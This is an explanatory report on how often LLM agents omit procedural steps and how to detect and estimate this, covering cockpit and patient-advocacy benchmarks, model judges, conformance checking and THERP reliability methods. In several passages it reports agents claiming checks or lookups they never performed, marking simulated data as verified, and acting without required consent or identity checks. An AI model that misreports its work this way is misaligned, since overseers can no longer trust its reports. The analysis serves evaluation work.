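*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as copilots in emergencies on two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The agent reads instruments and sets switches while an imagined captain flies. Each model attempted 73 tasks, based on the manufacturers' handbooks, three times each, for a total of 2,628 runs. A run succeeded only if it met every goal for the aircraft's final state and broke no safety rule along the way. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded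 in 72.6% of its runs and the weakest in 12.3%.

Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 (66.6%) met all the critical goals but missed at least one other. Another 516 (32.2%) missed a critical goal. The remaining 20 met every goal but broke a safety rule.

The large first group resembles post-completion error, especially since the instructions had warned agents that normal readings don't mean the procedure is complete. In a post-completion error, the missing steps come after the critical ones, but Yuan and colleagues don't report whether that happened here. A goal can also fail because the agent chose a wrong setting, which is an error of commission.

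The agents had no written checklist and no tool for looking one up, so they had to recall the handbook's procedures from training. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many steps an agent would omit with the procedure in front of it. General knowledge of aviation doesn't fully explain the differences between models either. Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on a separate multiple-choice test of 1,200 questions, but it succeeded in only 18.7% of cockpit runs, compared with 46.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

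The repeated runs give better evidence about what the agents knew. For each step omitted in a failed run, Yuan and colleagues checked whether the same model had done it in either of its other two runs of that task. The share of omitted steps that it had done ranged from 44.4% for GLM-5.1 to 89.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was about 61% of the 3,495 records pooled from all 12 models. So in most cases the agent was able to do the step it left out.

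These steps may still be unreliable, because a step that an agent does in only 38% of runs has about a 62% chance of appearing in at least one of two other runs (1 − 0.62² ≈ 0.62). A step that an agent does in 30% of runs will be missing from all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so three runs are too few to conclude that the agent never knew the step. The records also can't be used as an omission rate, because they come only from failed runs and count a step twice if it is linked to two failed goals.

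Yuan and colleagues then read all 557 failed runs by four models that return their reasoning and derived six labels from them. The last column of the table matches these labels to the causes above.

| Label | What the agent does | Share of the 557 runs | Corresponding cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent execution | Omits, without explanation, a step it does in another run of the same scenario, or changes a correct setting to a wrong one | 54.4% | Done in some runs but not others |
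| Reasoned deviation | Gives a reason and acts against the handbook | 39.1% | Rejected for a stated reason |
| Missing critical steps | Never does or mentions a required step in any run of the scenario | Under 39.1% | Never known |
| Acting against feedback | Reads a warning, then does something unsafe or ends the run | Under 39.1% | Early stopping, or an error of commission |
| Execution drift | Lists a step and then omits it, or claims to have done it | Under 39.1% | Planned and then dropped |
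| Misreading the state | Misinterprets an instrument or instruction and acts on that | Under 39.1% | Rejected for a stated reason, if a step is missing |

A run can have more than one label, so the shares need not add up to 100%. No label covers impossible steps, because a reference program had completed every task before the test. The labels don't match the causes exactly. Yuan and colleagues count changing a correct setting to a wrong one as inconsistent execution, so the 54.4% includes some errors of commission.

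One run shows how an omission can lead to worse errors. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery on, writing that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". The fire could not go out while the battery was on. The agent checked the warning panel five more times, and the panel showed an electrical fire each time. The agent concluded that the warning might stay on until a reset, opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the run with the warning still showing. An omission count would include the failure to turn off the battery and a few later missed steps, but not the decision to restore power during a fire.

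Different models often gave the same reasons. After an alternator fault, for example, all four left a set of avionics on because pilots need radios and navigation, although the handbook says to turn it off. Reason would call this a rule-based mistake, which means applying a normally good rule where it doesn't fit. It also resembles his account of habit, since the agent does what is usually right in aircraft. Of Reason's features, this one has come closest to being tested on agents, though nobody varied how familiar the procedure was.

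### Comparison with MAST

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 types of failure in systems where several agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from seven such systems and more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. The types fall into three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and verification.

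MAST has no category for omissions, but several of its types are omissions or lead to them. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the failures, failure to ask for clarification 6.8%, premature termination 6.2% and withholding information 0.85%. Together they make up about 22%. The true share may be higher, because other types mix omission and commission. For instance, a mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%) could mean that an agent announced a step and did nothing, or that it did something else.

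MAST also uses a single list of categories for both what was left out and why. If a run stops before running its tests, an annotator could reasonably label it either premature termination or missing verification. The two-way classification records both the omitted check and its cause, early stopping.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* re-examines a trace that MAST's creators had labelled as a case of disobeying a role and withholding information. The labels describe how two of the agents behaved, but a count based on them would leave out the test that the agents never completed. Such labels are still easy to apply and useful for measuring how common a symptom is.

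Other classifications also spread omissions across several categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws on 27 papers to sort agent failures into six groups, including planning failures, tool errors and deterioration over long tasks. A missing step could belong in any of these three.

### Three omissions in a software release

Suppose an agent carries out three releases of the web service, and each leaves one receipt missing.

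In the first release, the database has changed, but the backup service has no record of a backup. The agent had written that no data could be lost because the update only adds a column. This is an omitted action (A8) that the agent rejected for a stated reason. If the agent then updated the database, it also made an error of commission, because the update required a completed backup.

In the second case, there is no monitoring result for the live service. The harness recorded that the agent tried twice and that the monitoring service rejected its password. This record is the evidence for classifying the omission as an omitted check (C1) caused by an impossible step. If the agent had only written that monitoring was unavailable, without trying, the analyst could not label the step impossible, even if the password would have failed. The support team also received no message, but that is not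 a second omission, because the message was due only after a successful check.

In the third, the live check passed but the chat system has no message to the support team. The agent's opening plan included the message, but after the check the agent wrote a summary of the release and stopped. This is an omitted communication, I1, in the closing position, which the agent planned and then dropped. It looks like a post-completion error, but one run can't show that the position caused the omission. The analyst could move the message to the middle of the procedure and see whether the agent omits it less often.

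### How far to trust the causes

Coders should have little trouble agreeing on the kind of step, because the step table can include a SHERPA code in each row before any run begins. The cause is harder to agree on. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If two coders agree on 40 of 50 omissions and would agree on 15 by chance, κ = (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

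Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but only after several rounds of resolving their disagreements. People can therefore learn to apply MAST consistently, though newcomers with only the written definitions might agree less. Yuan and colleagues report no agreement figure for their six labels. Anyone using the two-way classification should have two people code a sample separately, then calculate one kappa for the kind of step and another for the cause before the two discuss their labels.

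Language models could do the coding more cheaply. The model Cemri and colleagues used reached a kappa of 0.77, fairly close to the human figure. Other results are worse. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole debates between agents were sometimes right about broad categories but did poorly on specific errors. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, planted faults in successful runs, so they knew the right answers. GPT-5.1, the best model working alone, attributed failures correctly only 18.15% of the time. Their method, which first turns the trace into a structured graph, scored between 28.38% and 54.13% on the planted faults. For now, a model's label for a cause is best treated as a suggestion for a person to check.

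Identifying several of the causes also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which can be misleading. The risk is smaller for a step that the agent planned and then dropped, because writing the step down shows that the agent had the information. A stated reason for skipping a step is weaker evidence, because the agent may have produced it to justify an omission that had another cause.

Traces often don't show why an agent omitted something. In AeroCopilotBench, the four models failed to meet a goal or broke a safety rule 1,580 times, and in 990 of those cases (63%) the trace contained no visible explanation. The weakest model had 526 of these unexplained failures, while the two strongest had 109 and 114. Failures with a stated reason varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model.

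The stated reasons seem somewhat informative, because they help predict how other models perform. Yuan and colleagues picked out the four scenarios in which at least three of the four models had given the same kind of reason. Across all 12 models, each additional percentage point of overall success came with only 0.38 points more success on the 20 tasks in those scenarios, compared with 1.23 points on the other 53 tasks.

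The difficulty of the 20 tasks could explain part of the gap, but success rose by 1.42 points on 20 other tasks that the weakest models found equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning nobody read for this analysis, succeeded in 40% of its runs on the tasks with shared reasons and 80% of its runs on the comparison tasks. The reasons therefore point to misconceptions that many models probably share, but they don't prove what caused any particular omission.

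An experiment could test a single reason more directly. In the software release, the analyst could repeat the run several times with a sentence added to the prompt saying that new columns have caused data loss before. If the agent then makes the backup much more often, its stated reason probably mattered. But the added sentence might also work by drawing attention to data loss, so the analyst needs other runs where the prompt mentions backups without answering the agent's objection.

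## Detect dropped steps in a run

The finished work rarely shows that an agent dropped a step, but four kinds of detector can help. From least to most dependent on interpreting the trace, they are receipts and other records of the environment's state, tool-call matching, conformance checking, and language models acting as judges.

### Why a correct outcome is not enough

Checking only the result of a run takes the least work, but it can miss dropped steps. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers the same question about some code twice. In one run it searches for the files and reads them, and in the other it gives the same answer without looking anything up, so a check of the answer passes both runs.

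Sharma and colleagues found that 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Most of the violations were probably not omissions. AgentPex recorded 723 violations across all 140 Claude runs, successful or not, and 449 of them (62%) were the same formatting error, in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The clear omissions numbered 41 (about 6%): 11 skipped uses of the calculator and 30 skipped checks after a change.

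Sharma and colleagues don't count omissions separately for the 48 runs. The formatting slip seems to have occurred in 128 of the 140 runs. If so, only 12 runs were free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs contained it, and the slip alone could account for nearly all of the 48. A total like this can also hide the errors that matter most. For example, o4-mini never made the formatting slip, but seven times it changed a customer's account without the required identity check.

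*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires agents to follow the procedure as well as reach the required outcomes. Fourteen models acted as advocates for patients in 47 simulated cases, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs (46.7%), but also followed the procedure in only 667 (33.8%). Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each passed the full test in 52.5%.

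Of the 254 runs that reached the outcomes by an invalid route, 164 lacked a permission, 126 contained an action or message without the necessary evidence, and 88 contained a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one fault. The missing permissions come closest to omissions, because the agent never obtained the consent it needed, but acting without that consent was an error of commission. The most common evidence fault was acting before the evidence arrived, which Swain and Guttmann would call a sequential error. The 254 runs are therefore not a count of omissions either.

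Coding agents show a similar gap. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026; not the work of the same name by Sahoo and colleagues) combines automatic checks of the result with written reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the automatic checks in 23 of 32 runs. In at least 15 of the 32 reviews, GPT-5.4 reported that Gemini had skipped or merged steps, started editing too early or failed to stop at a checkpoint. In one case, it jumped from Step 2 to Step 8. At least six runs therefore passed the automatic checks despite having one of these reported faults. The reviews are weaker evidence than BABA-Bench's rules because GPT-5.4's agreement with human reviewers on this task is unpublished.

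The table shows how an outcome check and three stricter detectors would treat four invented runs of the software release. The agent has to back up the live database before updating it, and the new version works in all four runs.

| What the agent does | Outcome check | Receipt from the backup service | Match on the tool's name | Alignment with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no backup | Passes | Flags | Flags | Flags |
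| Backs up the test database instead | Passes | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Makes the backup after the update | Passes | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| Makes a valid backup with an unlisted command | Passes | Passes | False alarm | False alarm |

### Receipts and environment state

A receipt is the strongest evidence because it doesn't come from the agent. In the table, the backup service's record has to name the live database and be timestamped before the update. Checking those two details flags the second and third runs, and the record doesn't depend on which command the agent used.

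BABA-Bench applies this idea to every action. Its engine records which facts and permissions the agent has obtained and checks them each time the agent tries to act. In one case, a patient who wants a mobility scooter allows the agent to contact the primary care office. The agent later books an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gives the clinic the patient's date of birth and member number, and cites the consent given for the primary care office. A transcript search for "consent" would find many matches, but the engine flags the booking because it has no record of permission for that clinic.

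The timing of such checks also matters. In runs that achieved all the outcomes, the first missing permission typically came 42% of the way through. A check at the end would find the missing permission, but by then the agent may have sent private records to the wrong party.

A record of each step is more informative than the final state of a database, because reading data doesn't change it. Sophia's bookings would look the same whether or not the agent had checked them after cancelling. The harness has to log reads as well as changes to detect a skipped check.

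A receipt such as a log shows that the tests ran, but not that they tested anything useful. A receipt can also be missing because the service was slow to write it, so the detector should wait or check again before flagging a step. BABA-Bench excludes 134 rules of conduct from its grade because judging them requires reading the transcript.

Most of the effort comes at the start. For BABA-Bench, expert advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions in every case, and software then confirmed that a safe route existed. Checking a run afterwards takes almost no computing and gives the same answer every time. However, a language model translates the agent's requests into operations for the engine, and Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure how accurately it did this in the evaluated runs.

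This extra work reveals errors that comparing runs with each other cannot. In seven of the hardest cases, agents reached every outcome in 52 runs but broke a rule in all 52, usually by missing the same permission. An analyst who used those successful runs as the standard would have found nothing wrong.

### Matching tool calls

The next detector compares the log of tool calls, which harnesses usually keep already, with a list of required calls. It can reveal a skipped lookup or check that the final state would not show.

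The detector must check that the agent reads each reservation again after cancelling it. A search for the reading tool's name alone would pass Sophia's run, because her agent called that tool before it cancelled anything. *AgentLTL* supports rules about order by recording each call as an event with a type and the item it concerns. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order, such as "every cancellation is eventually followed by a check".

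A logged call may have failed, so the rule should also check the response. A single call can contain several steps, as when an agent runs one script that closes four valves, and the log may then show only the script's name. A rule can also raise a false alarm when the agent uses a valid tool that nobody listed. Running the rules takes very little compute, but someone has to revise them whenever a tool or procedure changes.

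### Conformance checking

Checking each call separately becomes awkward when a procedure has many steps in a set order. Conformance checking, a method from business process research, compares the whole trace with a model of the procedure. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) identifies alignment as the leading technique. An alignment makes the trace fit the model by inserting and deleting as few activities as possible.

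Suppose part of a release has five steps: freeze the code (A), run the tests (B), back up the database (C), update it (D) and start the new code (E). The procedure is A B C D E and the trace is A B D E. Comparing them position by position gives three mismatches, because D stands where C should be, E stands where D should be, and the fifth place is empty. An alignment avoids this by leaving a gap:

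| Procedure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | A | B | (gap) | D | E |
| Type of move | Synchronous | Synchronous | Model | Synchronous | Synchronous |

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) defines three possible moves. A synchronous move pairs a step in the trace with the same step in the model. A model move marks a step that the model requires and the trace lacks. A log move marks an extra step in the trace. If synchronous moves carry no penalty and the other two carry a penalty of 1 each, this alignment has a total penalty of 1. No alignment can have a lower total, because the trace contains no C. The detector therefore reports one omission, the backup.

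The usual summary score is fitness, which is 1 minus the cost of the best alignment divided by the cost of the worst. The worst alignment here pairs nothing, so it needs four log moves and five model moves and costs 9. Fitness is therefore 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, although the agent omitted 20% of the steps. Extra steps also lower fitness. To estimate an omission rate, the analyst should count the model moves instead of using fitness.

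A model move can mean that the agent did a step out of order rather than omitting it. If the agent updates the database (D) before backing it up (C), the trace is A B D C E. One best alignment marks C as missing before D and as an extra step after it. Another, also with two mismatches, marks D as extra before C and missing after it. Before counting an omission, the analyst should check whether the "missing" step appears elsewhere in the trace.

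Optional branches can hide real omissions. Steps C and D apply only if the database has changed, so a model of the procedure also has to accept the trace A B E. If the database did change and the agent skipped both steps, the trace is still A B E and the alignment shows no deviation. The detector can catch this omission only if the model accounts for whether the database changed, for example by using the script that compares the old and new code.

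Detecting dropped steps in a real trace requires matching each command to a step. If a language model does the matching, its mistakes carry over into the detector's results. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for smartphone agents, used a model to match traces to a graph of steps. On 100 traces, the model agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. This agreement is good, but if agents omit only 2% of steps, a 7% error rate in the matching could produce more false omissions than real ones. Repeating the matching five times gave 98.7% consistent results, but this consistency doesn't establish that the matches were correct.

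Writing the model of the procedure takes most of the effort. Finding the best alignment is quick for a fixed sequence like this one, but can be slow when a procedure has many parallel branches.

### Model judges

A model judge reads the trace and reports what is missing. It can handle steps that leave no receipt and routes nobody anticipated. It is also fairly cheap. Checking a run with AgentPex took about nine calls to GPT-5 mini and 139 seconds, and cost two cents. Extracting the rules from each set of instructions took another five calls. The main difficulty is that language models are much worse at detecting omissions than additions.

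*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of lines it reported that were actually missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes from GitHub. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Performance on omissions was 56.9% lower on average.

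Fu and colleagues suggest that models overlook missing lines because of how transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, process text. A transformer finds relevant passages by comparing a "query" with a "key" for each piece of text, and a missing line has no key. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholders also showed where the gaps were.

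*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on the model's design. A reviewer can challenge a wrong item on a list, but has to work out the list again to find a missing one. In the paper's tests, models detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

In AbsenceBench, models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for agents because dropped steps in a run are usually few. Extra reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 more tokens per document. All the models in the study are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

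Newer work finds the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on medical notes that an AI drafts from a recorded consultation. The judge read the transcript and the note. They made 500 flawed notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and compared each with a correct version. When the error was an addition or alteration, eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50–63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

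A judge normally has no correct version for comparison. When judges saw one note at a time, the best design that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Telling judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes of both kinds. With that instruction, the designs that gave a yes-or-no answer flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission and 32% of complete notes.

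Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed most of the notes with an omission.

An analyst of agents already has the list in the step table. Instead of asking a judge whether anything is missing from a release, the analyst can ask it to quote the entry that shows a backup of the live database, or to answer "absent". The improvement may be larger or smaller for agents' traces than for medical notes, but the reason for it should still apply. The list also has to be realistic. One crude version of the method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes,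 because no real note contains everything said. A step table that lists optional steps as required would cause similar false alarms.

Both of the better methods failed when the note repeated the removed fact under another heading. In a trace, the closest equivalent is probably an agent saying that the backup is complete when no backup was made. The judge should therefore accept only tool results as evidence.

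Judges seem to do better on plans. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) asked four models to find errors in recorded sequences of household actions, such as making a sandwich. In a single pass, the judges found 68–80% of the errors, and 85–100% of the actions they flagged were real errors. When a second model revised the plan and the judge checked it again, the best judge found 90% of the errors, though one judge, DeepSeek-R1, never improved on its first pass.

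These figures combine missing, unnecessary and contradictory actions, with no separate figure for omissions. The judges could read an unnecessary action but not a missing one. Given this and the other results, they probably missed a larger share of the omissions than of the errors overall.

### Evidence that agents do not use

Traces often contain signs of trouble that make detection possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

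Many of these errors were not omissions. The largest group, 42%, were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, including claims of lookups and checks that the agent never carried out.

The annotator was a language model, Claude, and there is no figure for its agreement with people. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows an indirect comparison. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark in 52 of them (59%). The two steps can differ even when both are marked correctly, because an error can start before the step that makes failure inevitable. The comparison also doesn't test whether Claude was right that the contradicting evidence was there.

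The sample contains only failures, and Claude knew each run had failed when it read the trace, which makes warning signs easier to find. Successful runs may contain contradictions too, so a detector tuned to these signs needs testing on successful runs to measure how often it raises false alarms.

The study's firmest finding came from a plain text search. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the original label listed a different agent as the cause of the failure. The steps missing after the crash still count as omissions, but they are missing because the harness stopped the run early. A detector should look for such crashes before anyone asks a judge what the agents did wrong.

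### Test the detector on planted omissions

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real omissions that it flags. Its specificity is the share of completed steps that it does not flag. Measuring both requires runs in which the analyst knows which steps are missing.

Checking only what a detector flags doesn't show how many violations it misses. Sharma and colleagues had people examine 13 violations reported by one of AgentPex's judges, and all 13 were real. With such a small sample, as many as a fifth of the judge's flags could still be wrong. The check also provides almost no evidence about the judge's sensitivity, because the reviewers looked at only two cases that it had passed.

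The usual solution is to plant omissions, but this is difficult. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Deleting a backup step from a finished trace would raise the same problem, since later messages may still quote the backup's number. A detector could score well by picking up that mismatch, which a real omission would not produce.

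For agents it is better to plant the omission before the run, because the rest of the trace then follows from it. The analyst can delete the backup step from the agent's instructions, let the agent carry out the release, and check the backup service to confirm that no backup exists. An agent that was never told about a step may behave differently from one that forgot it, so the test should also include real omissions that people have found by hand.

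The planted omissions should cover actions, checks and closing messages, because a detector may do well on one kind and badly on another. The test also needs complete runs, including some that take unusual but valid routes, which are likely to cause false alarms. A detector that finds 80 of 100 planted omissions has a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

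### Correct the count for the detector's errors

Suppose that agents truly omit 36 of the 1,800 required steps in the 100 releases, a rate of 2%. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would produce these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 28.8 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Completed | 35.3 | 1,728.7 | 1,764 |
| Total | 64.1 | 1,735.9 | 1,800 |

The detector raises about 64 flags, of which only 29 (45%) are correct. It wrongly flags just 2% of completed steps, but completed steps outnumber omitted ones 49 to 1. Counting every flag as an omission would give an omission rate of 64.1 / 1,800 ≈ 3.6%, nearly twice the true rate.

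The analyst can correct for this. Let p be the true omission rate, q the share of steps flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from omitted steps that the detector catches and completed steps that it flags by mistake:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

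In the example, p = (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The estimated omission rate depends heavily on specificity. With the same 64 flags, assuming a specificity of 97% gives an estimate of 0.7%, while assuming 99% gives 3.2%. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives 2.3% or 1.8%. When omissions are rare, most of the testing effort should therefore go into completed steps. Even a test on 1,000 completed steps that produced 20 false alarms would leave a range of about 1.3% to 3.1% for the false-alarm rate.

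If the detector flags fewer steps than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. In that case, the analyst can't distinguish the omission rate from zero and should report that.

The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which flags are right. A person can check all 64 flags against the receipts, which would reveal the 29 real omissions but not the seven that the detector missed. Those seven are spread over about 1,736 unflagged steps, so a random sample of 250 would contain about one of them.

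The formula also assumes that the detector performs as well on the real runs as it did in the test. If it finds 95% of missing actions but only 60% of missing checks, its overall sensitivity depends on how many of each the agents omit, and that mix can change with a new model. It is safer to correct the counts for actions and checks separately and then add them.

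## Estimate how often steps are omitted

After counting the missing steps in past runs, an analyst has to estimate how often the agent will omit steps in future and how uncertain that estimate is. Analysts of nuclear plants take error probabilities from published tables and adjust them to the situation. Agents can be run repeatedly, which makes most of those tables unnecessary, but the parts of the method that cover checking, recovery and consequences still apply.

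### THERP step by step

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), traces the field to studies of aircraft weapons at Sandia in the 1950s. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) describes an early version of THERP, and the 1983 Handbook contains the mature version.

In the coolant leak that Bell and Swain analyse, a senior operator orders a colleague to do three tasks outside the control room: check a valve in a stairwell, set the valves around the pump rooms, and isolate those rooms. The senior operator may also forget to give the order, so there are four possible omissions.

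The analyst first draws an event tree. Each fork represents a possible error, with success on the left and failure on the right. The probability at each fork depends on what happened at the forks above it. Any of the four omissions counts as a failure here, so Bell and Swain follow only the path with no errors.

Each fork then gets a nominal probability, the Handbook's estimate for that kind of error under ordinary conditions. All four omissions start at 0.01. For the three outside tasks, this value comes from a table for spoken instructions, because the operator won't carry the written procedure around the plant.

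Next, the analyst adjusts for performance shaping factors. The emergency puts everyone under moderately high stress, which doubles the probability of each omission. Protective clothing doubles it again for the three outside tasks. The analyst then allows for dependence. A colleague may remind the senior operator to give the order, but people dealing with the same emergency tend to miss the same things, so the reminder comes only about half the time.

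| Omission | Nominal | After stress and clothing | After dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order never given | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Stairwell valve not checked | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pump-room valves not set | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rooms not isolated | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The probability of no omission is 0.99 × 0.96³ ≈ 0.88, which leaves a 12% chance of at least one. The nominal values would have given about a 4% chance, so the result depends heavily on the adjustments. Bell and Swain concede that doubling twice may be too cautious for some analyses.

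People can sometimes recover from an omission. A control-room operator has about a 1% chance (0.0102) of forgetting to watch the level in the storage tank, but an alarm also sounds when the level gets low. If ten alarms sound at once, the Handbook gives a 5% chance of failing to respond to any particular one, so the chance of missing both the level and the alarm is 0.0102 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005. Bell and Swain recommend leaving recovery out of the first calculation, because it can only lower the risk, and then adding it for accident sequences that still look important.

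Finally, the Handbook gives each probability an error factor, usually 3, to set its uncertainty bounds. Dividing the probability by this factor gives the lower bound and multiplying gives the upper, so 0.01 has a range of about 0.003 to 0.03. The bounds are meant to cover the 5th to 95th percentiles of what would happen across all plausible situations. They come from judgement, and Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits.

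### The omission table

The Handbook's probability of omitting a step in a written procedure depends on the length of the list and on whether people tick off each step as they do it.

| How people use the procedure | Up to 10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With check-off, used correctly | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Without check-off, or with check-off used incorrectly | 0.003 | 0.01 |

All four values have an error factor of 3. If a procedure is available but people don't use it, the probability of omitting a step is 0.05 regardless of the procedure's length, with an error factor of 5.

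The analyst counts the steps in the whole list, even when studying only part of it. Bell and Swain study fewer than ten steps of the leak procedure but use 0.01, because the operator is working through more than ten. They use the same figure for every omission from the written procedure, since their model assumes that the nature of a step doesn't affect the chance of forgetting it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with research on post-completion errors, in which people forget final steps far more often than others.

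For a software release with 20 steps and no check-off, the table would predict 18 omissions in 1,800 opportunities (1%), with a range of about 6 to 54. The agent in the running example omitted 36 steps, which is within that range. This is no evidence that the table works for agents, because many different agents would have counts within such a wide range.

### Dependence between a worker and a reviewer

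Suppose a reviewer working independently would miss 10% of the omissions in a release. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the worker, the reviewer will miss more than 10% of the worker's omissions. THERP has five levels of dependence, with a formula for each. Kelly and Boring give the same five formulas for SPAR-H. In the table, N is the reviewer's chance of missing an omission when working independently, and the last column applies each formula to the agent's 36 omissions.

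| Dependence | Chance that the reviewer misses it | With N = 0.10 | Omissions left out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 5.2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 8.2 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 19.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 36 |

At high dependence, the reviewer misses (1 + 0.10) / 2 = 55% of the worker's omissions. If the worker omits 2% of steps, the review leaves 0.02 × 0.55 = 1.1% of steps omitted, compared with 0.2% if their errors were independent.

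The formulas are easier to understand as mixtures. At high dependence, the reviewer repeats the worker's error half the time and behaves independently the other half. At moderate dependence, the reviewer repeats it one time in seven, and at low dependence, one time in twenty. At high dependence, even a reviewer who would miss nothing when working alone catches only half of the worker's omissions, so making the reviewer more careful has limited value unless the dependence also falls.

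Choosing the level of dependence takes judgement, because Bell and Swain offer no firm rules beyond deciding whether the situation is closer to zero or to complete dependence. SPAR-H has a table based on whether the same crew does both tasks, how close the tasks are in time and place, and whether there are new cues. It assigns complete dependence to the same crew working soon afterwards in the same place, and low dependence to a different crew working much later. By analogy, a copy of the same model that reviews the work immediately, with the same context, would be at or near the top of the scale.

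For agents, the analyst can measure dependence instead of guessing it. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of omissions that the analyst planted at random, but 55% of those that the worker made unprompted. If the reviewer repeats the worker's error in a share D of cases and misses 10% of the rest, then 0.55 = D + (1 − D) × 0.10, which gives D = 0.5, or high dependence. The planted omissions need to be about as easy to spot as the real ones, or D will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

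### Other methods

| Method | Starts from | Then | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP (1983) | A table value for each elementary step | Multiplies for stress and other factors, then allows for dependence and recovery | Mostly extrapolation from similar work outside nuclear plants |
| HEART (1986) | A probability for one of nine generic kinds of task | Multiplies for any of 38 error-producing conditions, scaled by how strongly each applies | Ergonomics research and judgement |
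| CREAM (1998) | Nine conditions of work | Classifies the operator's control of the situation into one of four modes, each with a range of probabilities | Published estimates and judgement |
| SPAR-H (2005) | 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action | Multiplies for eight factors | Largely the values in earlier methods |
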